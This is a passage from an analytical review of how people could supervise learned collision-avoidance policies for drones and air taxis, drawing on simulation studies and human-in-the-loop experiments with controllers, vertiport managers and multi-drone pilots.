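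A language model might seem easier to supervise, because it reads descriptions of the traffic in ordinary words. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (Sharifi, Zongo and Wei, 2026) converted each drone's situation over Frisco into text and asked a model with 7 billion parameters whether to accelerate, hold or decelerate. Before training on the task, the model gave the desired answer 27% of the time, worse than random guessing. After training on some 38,000 examples, that rose to 88%. A reinforcement method that rewarded the better of several sampled answers reached only 53%.

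If errors were independent, a model that scores 88% on single decisions would get ten in a row right only 28% of the time. In traffic that mixed ten drones run by the model with others following rules, near-collisions fell from 3.4–4.0 per run to 1.0–1.9. Depending on the scenario, 52–77% of the model's drones finished without a near-collision. These figures come from only ten runs per scenario, but they show too many near-collisions to call the tool safe.

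The paper describes the training examples as "human-aligned", but the desired answers came from a hand-written set of rules, not from controllers or pilots. A model that scored 100% would only reproduce those rules, using much more computation. Each answer takes about 0.2 seconds, and the time grows in proportion to the number of drones, so 30 drones would need 6 seconds per round. To save time and memory, the developers limited answers to ten tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. This leaves room for a command but little room for a reason, so the supervisor would get the same three words as from any other tool.

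### Failures that look like normal traffic

Unfair yielding between drones is a failure that is easy to miss. When both companies in the Frisco simulation used learned policies, the company with weaker drones took 8.94 minutes per flight, compared with 7.23 for its rival. Sharifi and colleagues conclude that the policies settle into behaviour that favours the stronger fleet, but their table weakens this conclusion because two sets of rules produced a similar gap. Much of the gap may come from the drones themselves, since at top speed the weaker type needs 5.7 minutes to fly the route of roughly 10 kilometres and the stronger type needs 3.8.

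The test with identical drones is more convincing. In that test, flights by the company with the learned policy took almost 9% longer than flights by the company with fixed rules. One explanation is that the learned policy adapted to fixed rules that did not adapt in return, so it gave way more often. A fleet manager would see only drones slowing down near other drones, which is what they should do. The pattern becomes visible when someone compares both companies' flight times over hundreds of flights, but neither fleet manager has the other's records.

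Wrong positions are more dangerous. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) used false data to test a policy trained with accurate satellite navigation (GNSS, which includes GPS). In each run, about 65 drones flew crossing and merging routes, choosing a speed change every second. At the worst setting, each reported position could be wrong by 60 metres both east–west and north–south, and each speed by 2 metres per second. The simulation used the errors that best concealed danger, as a deliberate attacker might.

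Suppose two drones are 90 metres apart on an east–west line, close enough to count as a near-collision in this study. If each drone's reported position is wrong by 60 metres in the direction away from the other drone, they appear to be 210 metres apart. A supervisor whose map uses the same positions sees a comfortable gap and has no reason to act. However closely they watched the map, the supervisor would need an independent source, such as radar or a camera, to detect the error.

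Zongo and Wei tested two runtime filters, safeguards that work during flight without changing the policy. Both start from the most dangerous situation consistent with the reported data, in which the drones are nearer to each other and approaching faster than they appear. In the most effective version, the filter shifts each drone's reported position in the example 42 metres towards the other, which reduces the separation used by the policy from 210 metres to 126.

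The action filter lets the policy choose from the original data and then checks its choice against a safety score. For two drones flying straight towards each other, the score is

safety score = distance² − 100² − α × distance × closing speed

where α sets how much the closing speed counts. The score may fall by at most 20% per second. If the choice breaks this limit, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that doesn't.

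With α set to 5 seconds, two drones 300 metres apart and closing at 20 metres per second have a score of 50,000. A second later they are 280 metres apart and the score is 40,400. That fall of about 19% is just within the limit, so the filter does nothing, although at this rate the drones will be 100 metres apart in nine more seconds.

The observation filter gives the policy the pessimistic picture and accepts whatever action the policy chooses. Averaged over all levels of navigation error, it reduced near-collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per run, while the action filter made no measurable difference. Zongo and Wei explain that the safety score covers only the next second, but the policy has learned manoeuvres that take many seconds, so overriding one step can spoil the rest. When they made the action filter more sensitive to closing speed, it did worse than no filter.

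A human supervisor who cancels a single speed change does much the same as the action filter and might spoil a manoeuvre in the same way. People can look further ahead than one second, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to test human interventions before counting them as a safeguard.

The observation filter has drawbacks. With accurate navigation, near-collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per run, or from two to eight over 100 runs, so chance may account for part of the difference. Drones also slow down more often than they need to, and Zongo and Wei have not yet measured the delay. Someone must decide how much navigation error the filter should assume, since too low a setting leaves the danger in place and too high a setting causes false alarms. Zongo and Wei suggest a higher setting between tall buildings than in suburbs, but a single delivery may pass through both. The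 filter also relies on correct headings, so an attacker who could falsify them might defeat it.

Even a working observation filter can confuse a supervisor. If the map shows the reported positions, a drone appears to brake for a neighbour 210 metres away, and the right manoeuvre looks like a fault. Showing the corrected positions isn't straightforward, because the filter calculates them separately for each pair of drones, so a drone between two others would have to appear in two places. The action filter is easier to explain and, as Zongo and Wei point out, gives a regulator a provable condition, which the observation filter does not.

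Traffic unlike the training data is also hard to spot. In the air-taxi simulations by Chen and colleagues, raising traffic from seven to nine flights per 200 seconds increased the estimated collision rate 36-fold. The average gap between flights shortened from 29 seconds to 22, which few people would notice on a map. The policy had trained with up to ten flights per 200 seconds, so a warning based on the training range would not have gone off. A supervisor would need to see the current number of flights next to a limit based on tested performance.

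Emergencies produce unfamiliar traffic too, since an aircraft in trouble may cut across every route to reach a landing site. Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi (2026) argue in *Plan-and-Avoid* that a learned tool for such cases would need training on a wide range of encounters and aircraft types and would be difficult to certify. They instead wrote rule-based software that plans a path for the aircraft in trouble and advises others to move, checking each suggested manoeuvre for new conflicts. In over 900 simulated forced landings amid recorded traffic around Washington, D.C., it found workable advice for all 575 conflicts, taking at most 5.7 seconds. This shows that rules can work in such simulations, but not that a learned policy would fail. Unlike a policy that only picks the next speed change, however, software that compares complete manoeuvres can show them to a supervisor.

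### What a simulation without people leaves out

These results depend on favourable assumptions. Except where Zongo and Wei deliberately introduced errors, the drones and air taxis generally know where their neighbours are. Every aircraft also takes part, so the simulations leave out cases such as a police helicopter without a transponder. Peng Wei co-wrote five of the studies, including those of 2020 and 2023, all of which use the open-source simulator BlueSky. Shared methods make the studies easier to compare, but a flaw in the simulator could affect all five.

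The studies also leave unsolved cases to a person or system outside the simulation. Brittain and colleagues would alert a controller, Aloor and Balakrishnan assume an intervention, and Chen and colleagues multiply by a factor for collision avoidance. None of these steps takes time or goes wrong in the simulated traffic. Experiments with people would have to test whether a controller would recognise the problem or make it worse with a poor instruction.

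A low collision rate therefore doesn't show whether anyone could notice or repair the remaining failures. For example, two tools might each have one near-collision in five runs. A supervisor could make the first tool safer if the drones visibly converge for half a minute beforehand, but could do nothing about the second if the positions are wrong and the map looks fine until the drones meet.

Simulations could narrow this gap even without human participants. After each near-collision, researchers could rewind the run to the last moment when a speed change would have prevented it and record what a supervisor's map would have shown. If the map looked normal, or if less time remained than a person needs to respond, no supervisor could have prevented that failure. The remaining cases would be the ones worth testing with real controllers.

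## Experiments with controllers and vertiport managers handling urban traffic

Researchers have run several human-in-the-loop simulations of urban air traffic, in which real people handle simulated aircraft. In most of them, the people kept the aircraft apart themselves, by radio or by closing landing pads, and software did little more than display the traffic and give alerts. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well anyone would supervise a learned policy. They are more useful for judging how much traffic a person could take over if the software failed, and what that work would involve.

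### Air taxis among the traffic over Dallas

In the 2019 NASA study *Exploring human factors issues for urban air mobility operations*, Edwards, Verma and Keeler had six recently retired tower controllers handle air taxis alongside ordinary traffic over north Dallas. Two controllers worked each of three positions: a runway position at Dallas Fort Worth, the helicopter position at Dallas Love Field, and the tower at the smaller Addison airport. Each run lasted 40 minutes and contained 115, 167 or 225 air taxis, spaced 90, 60 or 45 seconds apart. Every four minutes, the controllers rated their workload from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

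Most of the taxis needed permission to enter Class B airspace, the controlled zone around the busiest airports. A controller who felt overloaded could answer "unable", and the simulation then removed the taxi.

The study compared three ways of working. Under current procedures, the pilot described the route, and the controller read out an altitude, a speed and a transponder code. The second used a letter of agreement, a standing arrangement between the taxi companies and the towers. The letter gave each route a name that implied all of those settings, so the controller only had to say the callsign and "cleared via", followed by the name. The third kept the letter and added new routes that avoided the approach and departure paths of airliners.

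The table shows the results for Dallas Fort Worth, where workload was generally highest. Each cell gives the average number of taxis a controller accepted, followed by the average workload rating. (Not every taxi in a run was due to pass through this sector.)

| Taxis in the run | Current procedures | Letter of agreement | Letter and new routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 80; 3.6 | 78; 2.1 | 74; 2.8 |
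| 167 | 100; 3.8 | 114; 3.1 | 107; 2.8 |
| 225 | 105; 4.4 | 159; 4.1 | 162; 4.4 |

With current procedures, the controllers seem to have been able to accept at most about 100 taxis. They accepted only five more in heavy traffic than in medium traffic. The letter of agreement let them accept about 50% more, probably because it saved time on the radio. Saephan and Sadler's queueing model used an average of 14 seconds per call. At that rate, one call from each of 162 taxis would take up 38 of the 40 minutes.

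In heavy traffic, the workload ratings hardly improved, because the controllers used the time they saved to accept more taxis. The benefit is clearer in the share of flights accepted. Under current procedures, that share fell from 85% in light traffic to 68% in heavy traffic across all three positions. With the letter, it was still 78% in heavy traffic, and with the new routes as well, it stayed at about 96% at every traffic level.

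The statistics are weaker than these figures suggest. With six controllers, Edwards and colleagues found a significant difference between procedures in the number of taxis accepted in heavy traffic, but none in workload at any traffic level. Their chi-squared value for workload in light traffic, 9.33 with two degrees of freedom, would normally be significant, so either the value or the conclusion is wrong. The averages also combine positions with very different jobs, since Addison never handled more than about 25 taxis. At Love Field, the two controllers using the new routes rated their workload at 4.55 in medium traffic and only 3.60 in heavy traffic. With two people per position, one bad run can produce this difference.

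A more serious gap is that the paper reports how many taxis the controllers accepted but not how well they kept them apart, so we can't tell whether the controllers who accepted 160 taxis missed conflicts among them. Edwards and colleagues chose to measure throughput because it varies more finely than the number of conflicts detected.

Refusing a flight also had no consequences in the simulation. Over a real city, a refused air taxi would still be flying on a small battery, and someone would have to find it another route or a place to land.

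### Corridors without routine radio calls

NASA returned to Dallas with Joby Aviation, which is developing an air taxi. Rosado Torres, Verma and colleagues describe 16 runs of 45 minutes with four retired controllers in a replica of a control tower, in *Subjective assessment of Initial and Mid-term UAM operations*. Each of the two airports had a local controller for the runways and a helicopter controller for the air taxis. The runs used either a letter of agreement under existing rules or, for a later stage of the industry, corridors in which pilots normally made no radio calls. The researchers tried each arrangement with low and high traffic.

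Without the routine calls, the helicopter controllers at both airports reported less work, but the local controller at Love Field reported more. Air taxis there had to cross active runways, and the two controllers had to agree on when each one could cross. Removing the routine calls did not reduce that coordination, and some of the work may have moved from one controller to the other.

The helicopter controllers rated the procedures' effectiveness at 4.8 or more out of 5 in the corridor runs, and one comment from Dallas Fort Worth was that without the procedures "the scenario would not even be possible". Practice may have raised these scores, because all the runs under existing rules came first and the controllers had already spent several days with the airspace and the equipment. Rosado Torres and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was so small.

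The corridors also reduced the information on the controllers' displays. Under existing rules, the label beside an air taxi inside Class B airspace showed its callsign, altitude and speed, but in a corridor it showed only the altitude and an asterisk. Controllers still rated the display as sufficient, at above 4.5, though those at Dallas Fort Worth suggested that a label should flash if its taxi strayed out of the corridor. A controller who noticed a stray taxi would presumably have to identify it before calling it.

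Verma, Mogford and colleagues (2024) give the main account of the simulation in *Evaluation of Initial and Mid-Term Air Traffic Procedures for Urban Air Mobility*. According to The Air Current's *How tweaks to ATC procedures can fast-track eVTOL airport shuttles* (2024), they conclude that fairly simple changes would let some busy airports take 40 to 55 air-taxi operations an hour without overwhelming controllers. Three of the eleven authors work for Joby, which has an interest in that conclusion. The number is modest compared with the 80 landings an hour that the industry hopes to handle on a single landing pad.

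### Los Angeles: gaps between airliners

The FAA's *Advanced Air Mobility Initial Services Assessment of eVTOL Aircraft Operations* (2026) covers two rounds of simulations at Los Angeles International Airport, with controllers who currently work in its tower. (eVTOLs are electric aircraft that take off and land vertically.) In October 2024, the controllers worked through 21 scenarios, and the researchers dropped one proposed vertiport, at a car-rental centre. Controllers in the tower had a limited view of it, and traffic there caused proximity alerts, extra radio work and a risk from wake turbulence, the swirling air behind a large aircraft.

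The second round, in April 2025, had seven runs of 34 to 50 minutes, each with 14 to 34 air-taxi take-offs and landings. Two controllers handled the northern and southern pairs of runways, and a third handled helicopters and air taxis. Pilots in linked simulators flew some of the taxis, and a crew flew a simulated Airbus A330 with a working collision avoidance system. The scenarios assumed daylight, good weather and a pilot on board every taxi.

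Today, the controller for the northern runways usually also works the helicopter position. After the simulations, the controllers said that this much air-taxi traffic would need a separate controller, and the radio records support this. In one of the two busiest runs, with 34 taxi flights and 12 helicopters in 48 minutes, transmissions in both directions took up 36% of the time on the helicopter frequency, and the northern runway frequency was busy for 29% of the time. One controller doing both jobs would have been talking or listening for about two-thirds of the run, not counting time spent watching aircraft, planning or coordinating with colleagues.

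Besides radio time, controllers had difficulty with two vertiports in the central terminal area. These lay between the northern and southern runways, so air taxis had to cross the path of airliners to reach them. Controllers had to find gaps in the arrivals and agree on each one with a colleague. A vertiport south of all the runways was easier, and the FAA thinks it could support about six arrivals and six departures in a 45-minute session if the tower coordinates with a neighbouring airport.

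The aircraft tracks showed one breach of wake separation, which lasted 39 seconds. An air taxi left the central terminal area and flew through the wake of an Airbus A330 that had just taken off. It was 0.66 nautical miles (about 1.2 kilometres) behind the A330, and the rule required 5 nautical miles. Wake turbulence doesn't appear on a radar display, so a controller has to infer it from an aircraft's type and where it has been.

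The controllers were more concerned when an air taxi unexpectedly broke off its landing and went around during the last two runs. It ended well only because there happened to be a gap between arriving airliners, and the controllers said they weren't sure what they would have done without one. They also worried that if a heavy jet and an air taxi both abandoned their landings, the jet's wake could trap the taxi between the runways.

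In the simulations, controllers often told an air taxi to pass behind an arriving airliner, and its pilot then kept clear by eye. This worked well when the instruction came early. An aircraft with nobody on board would need sensors good enough to do the same, or the controller would have to take back responsibility for keeping it clear.

The FAA report includes neither workload ratings nor the number of controllers who took part. Its conclusions about workload come from debriefings and traffic and radio records. These conclusions are still valuable because people who work at the airport every day can recognise a procedure that would not work there. For example, controllers and researchers dropped several planned scenarios because coastal fog often covers the routes.

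### What vertiport managers watched and missed

A vertiport manager has a different job, with fewer ways to intervene. Unverricht, Buck and colleagues, in *Vertiport Management from Simulation to Flight*, observed five NASA employees in this role during 46 operations at a test range in Virginia. Four had experience with drone missions, and the researchers chose a novice as the fifth. Traffic ran at 60 operations an hour over five landing pads at three vertiports. In the live sessions, two to five real aircraft flew at once and the rest were simulated.

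The managers had three screens, with a three-dimensional map, a schedule for each pad, and live video. They controlled traffic mainly by closing pads. In the test scenarios, a short closure made approaching aircraft slow down or go around, and a long closure sent them to another vertiport.

The managers tried to track the distance and time between aircraft, but they worried at least as much about the ground. They relied heavily on video to check whether the previous aircraft had cleared the pad and whether anyone was standing near it. When one aircraft failed to appear on a manager's displays, the manager followed it through the cameras and the radio. A supervisor would need independent information like this if the positions on the map were wrong.

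Time pressure was hardly noticeable until something went wrong. Then a manager had to close the pads one after another, and one participant lost track of aircraft while doing so. Another scrolled too far in a menu and had to go back. The displays added to the difficulty because the same aircraft had different identification numbers on different screens, and times were in a 12-hour format on one screen but a 24-hour format in a pop-up menu.

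In another incident, a remote operator diverted an aircraft a few seconds before its pad reopened. The manager knew the pad was about to open but had no way to tell the operator.

Because of these problems, the managers wanted one button to close a whole vertiport, a timeline of arriving aircraft, a clearer picture of the ground, and a voice link to the remote operators. They also asked for checklists and firm criteria for closing a pad. Unverricht and colleagues support the single button and suggest a long default closure, so the manager has time to work out what has happened.

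This would give the vertiport more time by shifting the problem to the aircraft on their way there. At 80 landings an hour, a five-minute closure would leave six or seven air taxis without their planned place to land, and all of them would need new instructions at about the same time.

When nothing went wrong, the managers got bored. Some said it was hard to concentrate and that listening to the pilots helped. Listening also helped them understand events. One manager saw an aircraft fail to descend as expected, then realised that it was following the published missed approach procedure and posed no threat. A learned policy that picks a new speed every few seconds follows no published procedure that a manager could recognise.

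The study is most useful as a source of problems to test for. The researchers analysed 506 written comments and interviewed the participants, but they did not measure how quickly managers noticed events or how many they missed. The managers had only a short briefing, so training would probably prevent some of their mistakes. Matching the identification numbers across the displays would prevent others. Boredom will probably be harder to fix, since it set in when traffic was running as planned.

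### Where manual handling becomes the limit

Figures for how much traffic one person can handle vary widely. At Dallas Fort Worth in 2019, a controller accepted air taxis at a rate of almost 160 an hour with current procedures and about 240 with the letter of agreement. In Los Angeles, a controller handled a little over 40 an hour and needed a lot of help from colleagues. Joby and NASA's figure of 40 to 55 an hour is close to the Los Angeles rate.

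Much of the difference probably comes from how much work each flight required of the controller. Many of the air taxis in the 2019 study were passing through on a fixed route, and a controller could clear them with one short call. In Los Angeles, many had to cross runways between airliners, and controllers had to negotiate each crossing separately. A limit on the number of aircraft is therefore of little use without a description of their routes. For the same reason, neither figure applies directly to a network of vertiports away from airports, where there may be no airliners to avoid but far more air taxis.

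Of the factors that limit how much traffic a person can handle, radio communication is the easiest to change. In both Dallas studies, controllers coped better when they and the pilots needed to talk less. But the vertiport managers wanted more radio communication because it helped them anticipate what aircraft would do. Removing routine calls therefore lets a person handle more traffic but leaves them less aware of what it is doing. This trade-off may be worthwhile in normal operations, but the experiments provide little evidence about abnormal ones. Most tested a few planned disruptions, and none tested the failure of a separation tool in dense traffic.

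Edwards and colleagues conclude that air-taxi traffic can't grow to a large scale if people control it as they control aircraft today. The evidence supports this, even though the samples are tiny. The two Dallas studies and the vertiport study had fifteen participants in total, and no session with controllers lasted longer than 50 minutes. Larger samples might well change the estimate of how much traffic controllers can handle, but radio calls and runway crossings would still increase with the number of flights.

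Manual takeover is therefore a poor backup for software that separates more traffic than a person could. In the Dallas study, a controller at the ceiling could refuse the next air taxi, but someone who takes over 200 of them from a failed tool cannot refuse any. Edwards and colleagues also point out that controllers find it easier to build a picture of the traffic when it grows gradually than when a session starts in a busy period. A controller taking over from a failed tool would have to start with heavy traffic.

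### A planned test of alerts and speed advice

In 2024, Suzuki and colleagues proposed an experiment to test whether a tool could raise the limit. Each participant would manage arrivals at a vertiport under nine conditions, which combine three levels of help (none, spacing alerts, and spacing alerts with speed advice) with three levels of error in the arrival times (for example, zero, one and two minutes). Participants could preview on the screen how a speed change would affect spacing before asking a crew to make it. The researchers would record landings per hour, delays, and the number and duration of losses of separation.

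The researchers expect both kinds of help to reduce workload, and managers to rely more on the speed advice as the arrival errors grow. They think managers without help will slow aircraft down to gain time, which would add to the delays. The paper states that nobody had yet run the experiment, and no results seem to have appeared since.

Suzuki and colleagues expect managers to feel more confident of their awareness when software detects the conflicts, yet they cite earlier research in which people's awareness of a situation fell as automation became more reliable. Both could be true, and a manager who feels well informed while knowing less would be a poor supervisor. The planned questionnaires can't detect this gap between confidence and awareness, so the experiment would also need an objective check, such as hiding an aircraft from the alerting software and timing how long the manager takes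 to notice it.

Speed control may also be unable to maintain separation in this design. Taxis are scheduled 45 seconds apart, the minimum allowed, so a full stream has no slack. If one taxi is a minute late, the one behind must lose a minute too, and so must every taxi after it until there is a gap in the schedule. A taxi that slows from 75 to 60 metres per second needs 18 kilometres, or five minutes of flight, to lose one minute. To lose two minutes, it needs 36 kilometres, more than half of a 15-minute trip. The manager takes charge only near the vertiport. Taxis can fly more slowly as they approach the pad, which would help, but the manager might still be unable to prevent some losses of separation. The researchers would have to identify those losses before blaming the manager or crediting the tool.

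Even this experiment would not involve a learned policy, since the paper leaves open how the software would calculate its advice. *The Vertiport Human Automation Teaming Toolbox (V-HATT)*, by Krois, Block and colleagues, describes a simulator that could come closer. It is meant to let a human vertiport operator work with automated scheduling and with advice on speed and holding, and researchers can change how much of the work is automated. An optimisation algorithm currently produces the schedule. One of the developers, Peng Wei, also co-wrote the studies of learned policies over Frisco, so the developers already have both the simulator and learned policies that could be connected to it.

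## Experiments with people who supervise several aircraft at once

The controllers in Dallas and Los Angeles each watched one piece of airspace. A remote supervisor's aircraft may be far apart, so the supervisor must keep shifting attention between them. Proponents expect having one person supervise several aircraft to save money and allow wider use of drones and passenger aircraft, according to Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. NASA has run several experiments on how much attention this requires.

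### One, three and five drones

The most detailed measurements come from Monk, Rorie and colleagues, in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. They asked sixteen working drone pilots, most of whose experience was military, to fly simulated MQ-9 Reapers in busy airspace over northern California. Each pilot flew three 40-minute sessions, with one, three and five drones, in an order that varied between pilots.

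The pilots' main duty was to keep every drone "well clear" of other traffic. A drone loses well clear roughly when another aircraft is within 450 feet of its height, is set to pass within 0.66 nautical miles (about 1.2 kilometres) and is 35 seconds or less from its closest point. Software predicted such losses and gave two kinds of alert that required action. A yellow "corrective" alert came about 55 seconds before the loss and left time to consult the air traffic controller. A red "warning" came about 25 seconds before it and required the pilot to manoeuvre at once and tell the controller afterwards. Coloured bands on the display marked the headings and heights to avoid, but the pilot chose the manoeuvre and sent it to the drone.

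The map showed traffic around only one drone at a time. Each of the other drones had a small panel showing its current alert, and the pilot had to click the panel to bring that drone up on the map and steer it. An alert sounded if any of the drones was in danger.

The pilots also sent the drones to circle over ground sites for four or five minutes each, timed this with an on-screen stopwatch, and answered chat messages. Twice per session they had to interrupt this work for an urgent camera search.

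Every session contained six scripted conflicts, however many drones the pilot supervised. In the sessions with three or five drones, two of the six conflicts began at the same time, one for the drone on the map and one for another drone. The table shows the average time from the alert to the pilot's first avoidance command.

| Conflict | 1 drone | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conflict, drone on the map | 12.7 s | 12.2 s | 12.4 s |
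| One conflict, drone not on the map | – | 14.3 s | 15.5 s |
| Two at once, drone on the map | – | 17.2 s | 17.0 s |
| Two at once, drone not on the map | – | 30.5 s | 28.1 s |

Across all conflicts, the average response time rose from 12.1 seconds with one drone to 15.0 with three and 15.2 with five, a statistically significant difference. Most of the increase came from simultaneous conflicts on different aircraft, which occurred only in the sessions with several drones. When Monk and colleagues compared only conflicts that occurred one at a time, which all three conditions included, they found no significant difference.

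### Why the type of conflict mattered more than the number of drones

Bringing another drone up on the map added only two or three seconds. The long delays happened because pilots dealt with the drone they were viewing and sent its command before turning to the other one. The times fit this account well, since 17 seconds for one drone plus about 13 for the next makes 30.

Pilots handled two threats to the same drone much more easily. *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018), a set of slides on the same experiment, gives an average of 14 seconds when two aircraft threatened a pilot's only drone. In that case, one manoeuvre can avoid both aircraft, and the pilot doesn't have to build up a new picture of the traffic.

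Some pilots didn't know about the other drone's conflict until its alert turned red and sounded again. The average pilot sent the late command about 30 seconds after the yellow alert, when 25 seconds remained before the loss and the red alert was due.

The experiment sensibly held the number of conflicts constant to isolate the effect of switching between aircraft. In real traffic, however, five drones would usually meet more conflicts than one. If each drone had met conflicts at the rate of the single-drone sessions, six in 40 minutes, five drones would have met 30. If these arrived at random, about one in five would have begun within 17 seconds of the previous one, compared with about one in 24 for a single drone. The number of aircraft therefore matters mainly because having more of them makes it more common for conflicts to begin close together.

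The delays would also matter more over a city. In the earlier head-on example, one of the two air taxis had to start turning within about 17 seconds. A supervisor working at the pace of these pilots might turn the first taxi just in time but would be far too late for another with the same problem.

### What slipped when no alert prompted the pilot

The pilots kept the drone well clear in all 86 conflicts when they had one drone, in 89 of 90 when they had three and in 87 of 89 when they had five. One loss of separation happened because a pilot with five drones responded too late to a red alert. In the other two, the pilot turned back towards the planned route too soon, an error that also occurred in the ACAS Xu trials. Monk and colleagues conclude that the alerts, designed for one pilot with one drone, worked surprisingly well with several.

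That conclusion is reasonable for the conditions they tested, but the margin of error is wide. Two losses in 89 conflicts are compatible with a true rate of anything from about 0.3% to 8%. Pilots also took longer to respond to red alerts as the number of drones rose, from 8.6 seconds with one to 11.2 with five, though the trend was too small to be significant with so few pilots. The analysis covers fifteen pilots because the researchers removed a sixteenth, whose response times and losses were extremely poor. Removing that pilot gives a cleaner comparison between one drone and five, but a company that hires sixteen supervisors might still employ someone similar.

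Performance on the other tasks declined much more. The table combines results from the paper and the slides. The chat times come from only ten pilots.

| Average per session | 1 drone | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Extra time circling a finished site | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Time to answer a chat message | 44 s | 69 s | 81 s |
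| Sites completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Workload score | 32 | 66 | 76 |

With three drones, pilots completed about three sites per drone. The fourth and fifth drones added fewer than two sites each, because they spent so much time circling over sites they had already finished.

Pilots got no alert when a site was finished or a conflict was over. Screen recordings showed them starting an avoidance manoeuvre, moving on to another drone, and then being late to return the first one to its route. They acted faster when the software alerted them than when they had to remember a task themselves.

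This matters for failures that don't trigger an alert, such as the false positions in Zongo and Wei's simulations. Nobody has timed how long a supervisor with five aircraft would take to find such an error, but the pilots' 214 seconds of unnecessary circling is not encouraging. (They may of course have cared less about a wasted loiter than about a collision.)

Afterwards, the pilots said that three drones were about the most they could comfortably manage. One called five "definitely the workload max" and recommended two-hour duty periods. About 70% would have accepted automatic avoidance for threats that needed immediate action. At the least, they wanted the map to switch automatically to the drone in danger. That would save the two or three seconds of clicking, but it wouldn't help much with two conflicts at once, since the pilot would still have to resolve them one at a time.

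### From one drone to pictures of ten

NASA's Langley Research Center has developed control software called MPATH for this research. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, by Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, describes the software's early trials in 2021 and 2022. Six operators flew simulated drones and seven flew real ones, always one drone per person. In some flights, software on board steered the drone around traffic or closed airspace while the operator watched. In others, the operator ordered an emergency landing and the software chose the site.

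The operators had only one aircraft to watch and found MPATH easy to use, but the feedback includes problems that would be worse with more aircraft. Flights usually produced several nuisance alerts. The drone's path during an automatic avoidance manoeuvre was unclear, partly because the test drones couldn't send MPATH the data to display it. According to one comment, the operator noticed a lost link to the drone only after the flight.

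In 2022 a member of the research team also controlled two drones at once, one real and one simulated, over several weeks. This was a trial of the equipment, without outside participants. The team wanted more information about the drone that wasn't selected and a way to switch between drones with one click. They also wanted MPATH to make the operator confirm which drone was selected before sending any command, since an operator with more than one aircraft can send a command to the wrong one.

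Another MPATH paper considered larger numbers of aircraft. Aerospace America reports that the researchers flew five real drones at once, each with its own supervisor. They then ran simulations in which one person monitored several aircraft, and asked operators about static mock-ups of a screen showing ten aircraft. The operators said that ten aircraft would leave them much less attention for the rest of the control station. The researchers wrote that going from four to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface.

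The paper probably dates from January 2024. The magazine's undated report says the paper was presented the previous week at the institute's SciTech Forum in Orlando. The conference record for a paper by Ballin, Barrows and colleagues (2024) shows that the forum met in Orlando from 8 to 12 January 2024.

Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended, took the paper as the first practical indication of the right ratio. She said the researchers indicated firmly that "more than four aircraft would be problematic". The data described in the magazine don't establish such a limit. The live flights had one supervisor per drone, so they can't show how many drones one person can supervise. The mock-ups were still pictures, so the operators were only predicting how they would cope with ten moving aircraft. Their predictions deserve some weight because they know the job, but predictions about ten aircraft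 are weak evidence about five or six. Michael Politowicz, a co-author of the paper, told the magazine that the results may not apply to all drone operations and that the answer depends on the operator's tasks.

Operators in the simulations said that they could not monitor several vehicles at once, and that automation would have to handle the routine parts of a flight so that they could attend to whatever went wrong. In other words, they could deal with one problem at a time, a limitation that Monk and colleagues had measured as a 30-second response.

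Langley's plan for multi-aircraft flights lets operators pass an "unhealthy" aircraft from one to another so that one person can concentrate on it, according to the *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025). The summary is by Aptima, a contractor that runs meetings of a NASA-sponsored group on m:N operation. Handing over the aircraft should work for a slowly developing fault, such as a failing sensor, but in a conflict that allows 17 seconds, the second person would hardly have time to understand the situation.

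A handover also interrupts whoever receives the aircraft. Chancey and Politowicz designed a study of interruptions in which 30 people with drone or pilot experience would watch recordings of two or four air taxis while a memory task repeatedly took them away from the screen. The recording would stop at random moments, and participants would have to say where the aircraft were and what the aircraft were doing. When the design was presented in October 2024, eight people had taken part and there were no results to report. Chancey and Politowicz cite an earlier experiment in which students watched up to three videos of vehicles. Interruptions reduced how well the students understood what they perceived, but did not significantly affect the perception itself. Similarly, a supervisor returning from a radio call might see every aircraft but miss that one is about to get too close to another.

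### Fleet managers and delivery-drone pilots

The people in the next two studies left more of the flying to software. *Progressive Development of Fleet Management Capabilities for a High Density Vertiplex Environment* (Hodell, 2024) describes NASA's High Density Vertiplex project, which develops tools for dense traffic around vertiports, including a workstation for fleet managers. In 2023 the project tested the workstation with six staff members at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Qualitative Data Coding of User Experience* (Costedoat, Hodell and Larson) reports that each participant completed five runs, with scenarios of about 20 minutes.

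The fleet manager chose a take-off time and assigned a route, and automation flew the aircraft from take-off to landing. When something went wrong, a message appeared and the manager selected a tool to deal with it. The hardest scenario began with an emergency landing that affected three aircraft. One broke off its approach and then diverted, another diverted directly, and the third slowed down. Several aircraft could realistically need attention together in this way, because they all depend on the same landing site.

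Almost 87% of the participants' comments on their general experience with the workstation were positive, but they most often asked for messages to be more noticeable. Some participants had mistaken messages for irrelevant pop-up windows or overlooked them entirely. Information was also spread over three pages, while the managers mostly watched the map.

Costedoat and colleagues collected comments and ratings, not response times, so they can't say how many messages the managers missed or how late they reacted. Still, the finding qualifies the good results with three and five drones. Those pilots had a spoken alarm for every conflict, and they kept separation because they heard it. Management by exception works only if the manager notices the exception, and a pleasant, quiet display can hide a failure to notice it.

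Delivery-drone pilots have supervised far more aircraft than the Reaper pilots did, without obvious difficulty. In the *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, part of the FAA-sponsored ASSURE research programme, Oregon State University and the delivery company Wing varied the number of nests (Wing's launch sites) under one pilot's control from 10 to 24. The pilots also had to handle one or two encounters with other aircraft by hand and deal with sudden changes in the weather.

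Aptima reported that workload stayed low to moderate throughout, and that neither workload nor situational awareness differed much between 10 and 24 nests. Awareness improved slightly with more drones in the air. Julie Adams, who presented the study, said that communication requirements, not the number of drones, drove changes in workload and performance. This agrees with the two Dallas studies, where fewer radio calls let controllers handle more air taxis.

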